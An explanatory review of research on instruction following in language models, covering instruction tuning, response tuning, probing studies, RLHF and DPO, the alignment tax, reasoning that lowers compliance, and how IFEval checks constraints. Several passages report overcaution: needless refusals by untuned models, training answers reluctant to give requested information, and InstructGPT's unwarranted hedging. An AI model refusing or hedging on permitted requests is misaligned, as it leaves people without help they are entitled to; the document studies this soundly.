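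Much of that gap may reflect the form of the answers. The test comes from the same collection as Tk-Instruct's training data, so Tk-Instruct had been trained on the expected style. Kung and Peng found that on the classification tasks, only 65% of T0's answers were among the permitted labels. Its accuracy was 34.0%, worse than the 42.6% expected from guessing randomly among the labels. When they forced the models to choose a permitted label, T0's accuracy rose to 51.3%, above the 47.1% of a small Tk-Instruct model. On tasks that require free text, Tk-Instruct still scored higher, with a ROUGE-L of 42.2 against T0's 27.4.

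Super-NaturalInstructions also compared two ways to enlarge the training data. Lou and colleagues report that more examples for the same tasks helped only a little, while more tasks helped substantially. Kung and Peng's experiments show how quickly the benefit of extra examples shrinks. They fine-tuned a version of T5 with 770 million parameters on the 756 training tasks. One example per task raised its accuracy on held-out classification tasks from 12.8% to 43%, and 200 examples per task raised it to 52%.

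The survey by Lou and colleagues concludes that the benefit of extra tasks also depends heavily on model size. Flan-PaLM, from 2022, is an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, and its creators varied both model size and the number of tasks. In the survey's comparison, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without instruction tuning beat the 8-billion-parameter version tuned on 1,836 tasks. More tasks usually helped a model of a given size, but the gains were unstable for the smallest model, an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5.

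FLAN, T0, Tk-Instruct and Flan-PaLM date from 2021 and 2022, and the experiments by Kung and Peng from 2023. The results do not establish that scale teaches instruction following. Lou and colleagues took their comparison from papers that used different benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that the best result is 100, so the trends are readable but the sizes of the gaps are hard to interpret. The tests also measure whether models answer research tasks correctly. A model with 540 billion parameters has learned far more facts than one with 8 billion, so it may give more correct answers without being any better at following instructions.

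### Can a model do well without using the instruction?

Lou and colleagues worry that training only makes reference outputs more likely, while the goal is for the model to learn to follow instructions. If every restaurant review in the training data comes with a request to judge sentiment, the model can learn to answer a review with "positive" or "negative" and ignore the request. Webson and Pavlick made this worry credible in 2021, when they found that models given few training examples often learned as fast from misleading templates as from good ones.

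Kung and Peng instruction-tuned T5 with the original task definitions from Super-NaturalInstructions and again with simplified ones. They reduced the definition of each classification task to its possible labels and removed the definitions of all other tasks. Models trained and tested with the simplified definitions did almost as well as those with the originals, whether they saw 10 or 800 examples per task.

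In another experiment, the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200 or more, models trained with correct worked examples did slightly better. But incorrect worked examples at test time lowered scores, so the models were using the worked examples in some way.

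Kung and Peng conclude that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns, especially the answer format. Their strongest evidence is that one training example per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, yet the resulting accuracy of 43% was almost exactly what choosing labels at random would give.

The simplified definitions are weaker evidence because every prompt in that experiment also contained two worked examples, which may have made the definition redundant. Two reviews marked "positive" and "negative", for instance, already show what the task is. Lou and colleagues describe a similar result by Gu and colleagues (2023), whose models relied on worked examples and neglected detailed definitions when both were present. This only matters when the definition contains a condition that the examples don't show.

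Models trained on more varied requests seem to use more of the instruction. Kung and Peng also tested the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they replaced the full definition with the simplified one, Alpaca's score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. A list of labels reveals most of what a classification task requires, but a free-text task without its definition could call for a summary, a title or a question, so the model needs the missing words.

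Part of the disagreement is about what counts as following an instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, uses a measure called instructional accuracy, which accepts an answer of the right type even if it is wrong. If a model is told to classify a glowing review and answers "negative", it has followed the instruction by this measure. Kung and Peng would call the same behaviour a superficial pattern. Both views are defensible, because a permitted label shows that the model has picked up one condition in the instruction, the range of allowed answers, but not that it has picked up what to decide.

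Some researchers have tried to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. MUFFIN pairs each input with many instructions. Symbol tuning, which Lou and colleagues attribute to Wei and colleagues (2023), replaces labels such as "positive" and "negative" in the worked examples with unrelated words such as "Foo" and "Bar". The model can't guess from the labels' usual meanings and has to work out the rule from the examples. Both methods leave the loss unchanged but alter which strategies can make it small.

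### Training on the answers alone

To test whether the instructions in the training data matter, Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples with an empty string and trained a model on the answers alone, a method they call response tuning. They then gave the model ordinary requests. A judge model compared each answer with that of the same base model after normal instruction tuning on LIMA, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

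They used Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, a model whose developers had not intentionally put instruction-tuning data into its pretraining. The team also trained both models on single narrow tasks:

| Training | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
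| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone came close to full instruction tuning. Some answers begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the missing instructions, but the OLMo result was almost the same after the team used an approximate method to remove those restatements. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* also found that models trained on answers alone could follow instructions.

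Even models trained on a single narrow task could often answer unrelated questions. A model trained only on poems usually wrote a sensible prose answer when asked how the American states got their names. The mathematics model did too, though it tended to end unrelated answers with four hash marks and a whole number, as its training examples did. The chess-trained models were the exception and answered almost everything with a list of moves.

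Hewitt and colleagues attribute the effect of training on answers to what the model already learned in pretraining. They took pairs of instructions from Alpaca and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the other instruction's answer. Llama-2 did so in 80.4% of cases before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. So the pretrained model could already match answers to instructions, but it didn't produce those answers because other continuations, such as another instruction, were more likely. Part of this matching must be simple association, because a text about tiramisu is more likely after any mention of tiramisu. Even so, training on answers could work by making answers in general more likely, with the model's existing associations determining which answer it gives.

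They then tried to produce the effect without any training, by adjusting Llama-2's next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, one changes the probabilities of 15 fixed words, and one penalises repetition. The 15 words include "I" and "We", with which the untuned model often began needless refusals. The rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule reduced it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

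The results weaken the survey's worry but don't remove it. The loss may teach a model little about using instructions, but pretraining has already taught it something, and modest changes are enough to bring that out. It is less clear how much instruction following such changes can produce. A model that wins 24% of comparisons loses about three quarters of them. The judge also rated answers overall, and Han and Huang's experiment showed that a judge can prefer the answers of a model that misses more word limits and format requirements. A pretrained model that associates "tiramisu" with recipes may still need a lot of training to follow the instruction "in exactly four steps".

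### Instructions that make no sense to people

In their survey, Lou and colleagues also point out that the instructions that work best are often not the ones a person would write, and they describe several ways to search for better wording automatically. Prasad and colleagues (2023) edit an instruction phrase by phrase, score each version on a small set of labelled examples, and keep the best. Gonen and colleagues (2023) choose among versions by the probability the model assigns to them, which requires no labels. Deng and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning. The resulting instructions can outperform ones that people have carefully rewritten, but they can also be incoherent, irrelevant to the task or even misleading.

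If an irrelevant sentence improves a model's answers, its meaning can't be the reason, which makes it harder to say that the model follows the instruction. A person who can't see why a prompt works also can't predict when it will stop working. Lou and colleagues note that Mishra and colleagues (2022) made instructions both readable and effective by itemising them and dividing tasks into steps, but this required laborious manual rewriting. They hope for a method that automatically rewrites instructions in a form that suits both people and models.

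### What happens inside the model

Researchers can read the formula that a semantic parser produces, but with a language model they have to examine its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether the answer will comply with the instruction.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, paired five types of constraint with the same 100 tasks and ran them on four models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. Using only activations from before the answer began, the probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of constraint, but 0.50 to 0.56 on a type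 absent from their training. An extended test with 25 types gave similar results.

A probe for "include these keywords" is therefore almost useless for "end with this sentence". Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reached a similar conclusion with nine tasks, from counting characters to writing in a formal register, and three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A single probe for all nine tasks was 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the average of the probes trained on each task separately. When they removed the information that the single probe used from the activations, most of the separate probes worked about as well as before. These results are evidence against a single internal signal for "I am complying", at least in small models.

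*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) measured how activations change when a prompt asks for an answer in a particular language. The changes for different languages pointed in partly similar directions. Models may therefore have loosely related mechanisms for answering in different languages, without having a single mechanism that also covers word limits.

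The two probing studies differ on when a model's compliance can be predicted. Heo and colleagues could predict it before the answer began, whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara found accuracy near chance until then and 85% to 95% once the answer was under way. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that the model monitors its compliance as it writes and does not plan it. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, which makes the finding poor evidence against planning. They built their datasets partly from existing texts, including deliberately incorrect answers. If a model did not write an answer, its activations before that answer cannot show whether the answer will comply. Once the text begins, a probe may just detect that it contains brackets or polite words.

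Probes show only that information is present. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations. One prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of "glyph". A second prompt is identical except that it asks for "fruit". The researchers ran both prompts, replaced the activations of the word "glyph" in the first run with those of "fruit" from the second, and let the model continue.

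In three Llama models, the swap usually changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange" when it was made in the early layers, but almost never after a certain layer. Changing the last token before the answer had an effect only after that layer, which suggests that the model had by then processed the word and passed the information on. In two-step tasks, the shift happened at about the same depth.

The effect in the earliest layers is unsurprising, since a swap there is nearly the same as editing the prompt. But the design avoids the main weakness of the older tests. Both "sigma" and "orange" are plausible answers to the same input, so a model can't get both prompts right without using the instruction. On these small tasks, which have one-word answers and require no outside knowledge, the model is therefore not just generating a likely Y.

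A model that follows an instruction in one case may not follow it reliably. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined whether models recognise what the sender of a message wants, for instance that they are not asking for feedback. The activations of six models, with up to 32 billion parameters, clearly represented this intent, even where it had to be inferred, but some of the models did not act on it. Strengthening a closely related direction in the activations changed the behaviour about as well as an explicit instruction did. Inferred wishes differ from written constraints, but the result suggests that models sometimes fail to comply with a request even after representing it.

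Heo and colleagues likewise shifted activations along the direction their probe had found, which raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random shifts lowered it. They also found that this direction was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or the constraint. This partly explains why rewording helps, because a different phrasing can put the model in a state where it is more likely to comply. It does not explain why an irrelevant or misleading sentence would produce such a state.

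A more direct approach would be to read the instructions from the model's activations. *PRISM* (2026) defines a task in which a second model receives these activations and lists, in ordinary language, the instructions they represent. Researchers can then count how many of the real instructions it recovers and how many it invents. A reliable second model would restore some of what the semantic parser offered, and researchers could try it on the prompts that work but make no sense to people.

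## What does training on human preferences add, and what does it cost?

Most requests have many acceptable answers, but instruction tuning makes one reference answer per instruction more likely and doesn't show the model which of two other answers a person would prefer. Comparing answers is often easier than writing them. Someone who couldn't write a good wedding speech can usually say which of two speeches is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

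### From rankings to a reward

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had instruction tuning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare per prompt.

The developers then train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number r for a prompt x and an answer y. Its loss for one pair is:

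$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue". One answer has two sentences and the other has five, and the labeller prefers the shorter one. If the reward model scores the shorter answer 1.5 and the longer one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the shorter answer relative to the longer one.

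The comparison doesn't record why the labeller chose the shorter answer. As with the lower-case answers in instruction tuning, the reward model could learn to check whether an answer follows the request or just to favour short answers.

### Staying close to the starting model

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which developers average over all prompts:

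$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lou and colleagues write it as a divergence between two output texts, one from each model. This is a simplification, because the KL divergence between two identical models is zero even when they write different texts by chance.

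For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after preference training to its probability before. Suppose the two-sentence answer is 50 tokens long and training has made each token 1.5 times as likely. The logarithm is 50 × ln 1.5, or about 20.3. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.41, so the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.09. If training had tripled the probability of each token, the penalty would be 1.10 and the reward would fall to 0.40.

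The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for texts similar to those it has seen. Without it, the language model can drift towards unusual answers that score well but people dislike. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF requires developers to train several models and to generate new answers throughout the last step. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids both. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is:

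$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is too expensive to compute. But the equation also works in reverse and gives the reward in terms of the model:

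$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

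At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training then triples the probability of the two-sentence answer and halves that of the five-sentence answer, the loss falls to 0.61 with β at 0.1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

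In the original DPO experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than RLHF with PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. But DPO learns from the same kind of comparison as RLHF, so it is just as hard for the model to learn why an answer was preferred.

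### What InstructGPT gained

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most prompts for the reward model came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, while contractors wrote most of the prompts for instruction tuning.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
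| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Only the prompt |

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

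These comparisons combine the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only instruction tuning on the contractors' written answers gives a better measure of what preferences add. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons, but it had also benefited from many more human judgements, so the figure doesn't show that a ranking improves a model more than a written answer of the same cost. The gain took little computation, since the final training run for the largest model used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

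The preferences covered much more than constraints. Labellers ranking answers for training were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluation. The evaluation guidelines define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. This covers some of the unwritten conditions that a list of constraints leaves out. But the labellers had to guess those conditions, because they had not written most of the prompts and could not see where customers would use the answers.

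Only 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint other than a safety one. Labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one person judged each. A preference for the answer with the right number of sentences is therefore one noisy influence among many on the reward.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks that require the model to use only the supplied text, it invented information in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. It still struggled with several constraints at once and with summaries of a set number of sentences. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it picked up this habit from its labellers, whom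 they had told to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

### The alignment tax

Alignment here means making a model act as people intend. Ouyang and colleagues aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. The first open problem Lou and colleagues list in their survey is the alignment tax, the abilities a model loses through alignment training.

InstructGPT provides direct measurements of it. These are scores for models with 175 billion parameters, without worked examples in the prompt:

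| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

RLHF lowered all four scores, by more than 20 points on SQuADv2. To reduce these drops, OpenAI also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the drop on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labellers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual one did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced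 the reward.

The table also shows that RLHF did not cause the whole decline. On DROP, the model with instruction tuning alone scored almost as badly as the one with RLHF. Comparing the two gives only a rough guide to the effect of each stage, because OpenAI trained the model without RLHF for longer than the one it used as the starting point for RLHF, and without the pretraining text it included when training that starting model.

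Part of the tax may come from a change in how models phrase their answers. DROP compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer, so a model can lose points by writing a full sentence. When the prompt contained worked examples, the model with instruction tuning alone scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. It evidently still had the ability and picked up the expected form of answer from the examples. The RLHF model without pretraining data reached only 27.8 with worked examples, so phrasing probably doesn't account for its whole loss.

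Lou and colleagues take their example of the tax from *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) and infer a trade-off between performance and safety. Bekbayev and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations from their chat app and a public dataset. They then removed from the data what they call aligned answers, in which the assistant was reluctant to give the information requested, and trained the model again.

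| Test | Llama 2 before training | All answers | Aligned answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The reported harm ranges from 4% to 33%. The 33% is for HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and is the difference between 20 solved problems and 15. The model solved 23 before either version of the training, so both made it worse at programming.

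This is weak evidence for a trade-off with safety. The experiment used one small model, private data and instruction tuning, not RLHF. The filter removed about a third of the dataset, but Bekbayev and colleagues did not compare the result with a model trained after removing a random third. They also note that many of the prompts with reluctant answers were not inappropriate, so some of the removed records were probably just unhelpful. They did not measure how safe either model was. The results make it plausible that needless refusals are bad training data. The InstructGPT measurements are better evidence of an alignment tax, though those models are also several years old now.

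### When reasoning lowers compliance

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported a trade-off in the other direction, where training for ability makes a model follow instructions less well. It tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. It introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to olympiad level, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. A prompt might ask for an answer in Chinese, without commas or with a fixed closing phrase.

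The best of the 23 open models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.7% of prompts, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so in 43.8%. To test whether reasoning was the cause of the low scores, Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen2.5 models to reason. They used worked solutions from a stronger model, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or both.

With both kinds of training, the general 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 32.8, but the share of MathIF prompts for which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% (67 prompts) to 7.6% (32 prompts). The other three models started at 10% or less and lost at most nine prompts, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The loss depends on how developers set up the training. With reinforcement learning alone, the 7-billion-parameter model's share fell to 10.5%, but it fell less, to 14.5%,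 when the model also earned a small reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

Fu and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. Compliance was lower when the chain was longer, but this is weak evidence on its own because harder problems also produce longer chains. For a more direct test, they forced a small model to continue each time it was about to stop reasoning, and its compliance fell as the number of forced continuations grew. They then repeated the constraint at the end of the chain. This raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. With the same reminder, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's share of correct solutions fell by 22 percentage points and its compliance barely improved.

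Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether the problem extends beyond mathematics. They ran models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Scores are the percentage of constraints met:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
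|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14, but the strongest models lost little on IFEval. Built-in reasoning also lowered IFEval scores slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with its thinking mode and 90.6 without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, scored 85.2, though the two models also differ in their training.

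When Li and colleagues read the answers, they found that reasoning helped with constraints that need planning, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added an explanation after the phrase that was supposed to end the answer. They also found that models with a chain of thought put less attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token, on the words of the constraint while writing the answer. A longer text spreads this weight over more tokens, so the lower attention may be a side effect of length rather than the cause of the failures.

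The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. In another test, models reviewed their reasoning and draft answer and could then revise them. With this review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 on IFEval, compared with 57.7 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 63.6 without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 92.1. But on ComplexBench, the same review often made answers worse, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.1 to 65.2.

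Both papers date from May 2025, so they can't show whether models released in 2026 still follow instructions less well when they reason. The small losses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek suggest that stronger models may be less affected, at least on simple constraints. But IFEval leaves little room to detect a difference between models that already meet about 90% of its constraints. A better test would be to run a 2026 model with reasoning on and off, using constraints it still often breaks.

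## How can a program check whether an instruction was followed?

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2023, uses programs to test whether a model's answer has the properties that the prompt asked for, such as a certain number of words. Unlike older benchmarks, it doesn't compare the model's answer with one written in advance.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Lou and colleagues use the term "task-centric" for evaluation based on conventional language tasks, where the main criterion is whether the model solved the task. Their examples include MMLU, BBH and the test set of Super-NaturalInstructions. Such tests usually rely on automatic scores like exact match and ROUGE.

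Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L, the score that Self-Instruct's filter uses, gives partial credit. If the longest word sequence that the answer y and the reference r share has ℓ words, the common form of the score combines the share of the answer that matches (P) with the share of the reference that matches (R):

$$P=\frac{\ell}{|y|},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{|r|},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

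Suppose a customer writes that the soup was cold and the waiter disappeared. The instruction is "Sum up the complaint about the waiter in at most five words", and the reference answer is "the waiter never came back".

| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Word-limit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter never came back | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| the waiter never came back again | 0 | 0.91 | Fail |
| nobody returned to serve us | 0 | 0.00 | Pass |
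| the soup was too hot | 0 | 0.20 | Pass |

"Nobody returned to serve us" is a good answer, but it shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on both older metrics. The six-word answer breaks the limit but still scores 0.91 on ROUGE-L. A program that counts words gives the right result on the limit for both answers, but it also accepts a false statement about the soup.

Lou and colleagues object that automatic scores of this kind are biased and mostly reflect superficial patterns in the text, and that most real requests are open-ended and have no official answer to compare with. Exact match still works well for multiple-choice questions, which have one short answer, provided the model gives it in the expected form.

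### How Zhou and colleagues built IFEval

Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human evaluators and the mistakes of judge models. They chose 25 types of constraint that they considered easy to verify or common in real applications, and sorted them into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "replied" at least twice |
| Language | 1 | Respond only in Korean |
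| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.P.S" |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word before answering |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Put the whole response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

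Simply attaching constraints to a request can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. It also tests only one way of phrasing each constraint. The team therefore made the prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each basic request.
2. They used a language model, prompted with a few examples, to find illogical combinations, and removed them.
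3. They used a language model in the same way to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

This produced 541 prompts. According to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), they contain 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt.

### Strict and loose checking

Strict checking applies each test to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. If the model puts an email's required postscript in bold type, as in `P.S. **I do like the cake**`, the email wrongly fails because of the asterisks.

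Loose checking tries to correct such errors with three changes to the text:

- removing asterisks used for bold or italic type
- removing the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The program can apply each change or leave it out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the answer, including the unchanged one. An answer y meets a constraint c if any of the versions T₁(y) to T₈(y) meets it:

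$$\text{loose}(y,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \mathbb{I}\big(T_t(y),c\big)$$

A loose score can never be lower than a strict one, because the unchanged answer is among the eight versions checked. But loose checking can pass an answer that didn't follow the instruction. Zhou and colleagues warn that an answer over a word limit can pass once the program removes its first line, so they use loose checking only to complement strict checking.

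The formula also tests each constraint separately, so it can wrongly pass an answer when different versions satisfy different constraints. Suppose the prompt is "Describe the town in at most 50 words and use the word *harbour*". The answer has three lines of 20, 40 and 5 words, and "harbour" appears only in the first. The full answer contains "harbour" but has 65 words. Removing the first line brings it down to 45 words but also removes "harbour". Loose checking therefore passes both constraints, although none of the eight versions meets both.

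### Two ways to count successes

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. Consider three prompts:

| Prompt | Constraints | Met | All met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a limerick without commas | 1 | 1 | Yes |
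| Write an email in at most 100 words, ending with a postscript | 2 | 1 | No |
| Describe a hotel in four bullet points, with a title, using the word "quiet" twice | 3 | 2 | No |

The model meets every constraint in one of three prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 33%. It meets four of six constraints, so its constraint-level accuracy is 67%. If both failures had been in the hotel description, prompt-level accuracy would rise to 67% and constraint-level accuracy would not change.

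In practice, missed constraints are fairly spread out across prompts. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model passed 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%) and met 647 of the 834 constraints (77.6%) under strict checking. It missed 187 constraints across 161 failed prompts, so at least 135 of those prompts missed only one constraint.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

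Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023:

| Accuracy | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Constraint-level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Constraint-level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

The IFEval paper cautions against comparing its scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S directly, because PaLM 2 S was a much smaller model. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 model announcement, *Qwen3.5*, reports IFEval scores for Alibaba's own models and their competitors. IFBench, a later benchmark, includes types of constraint that IFEval lacks.

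| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 |

Much smaller models come close to these scores. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 95.0 for a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, which is higher than the score of its 397-billion-parameter model. The team reports 89.8 for a version with only 4 billion parameters.

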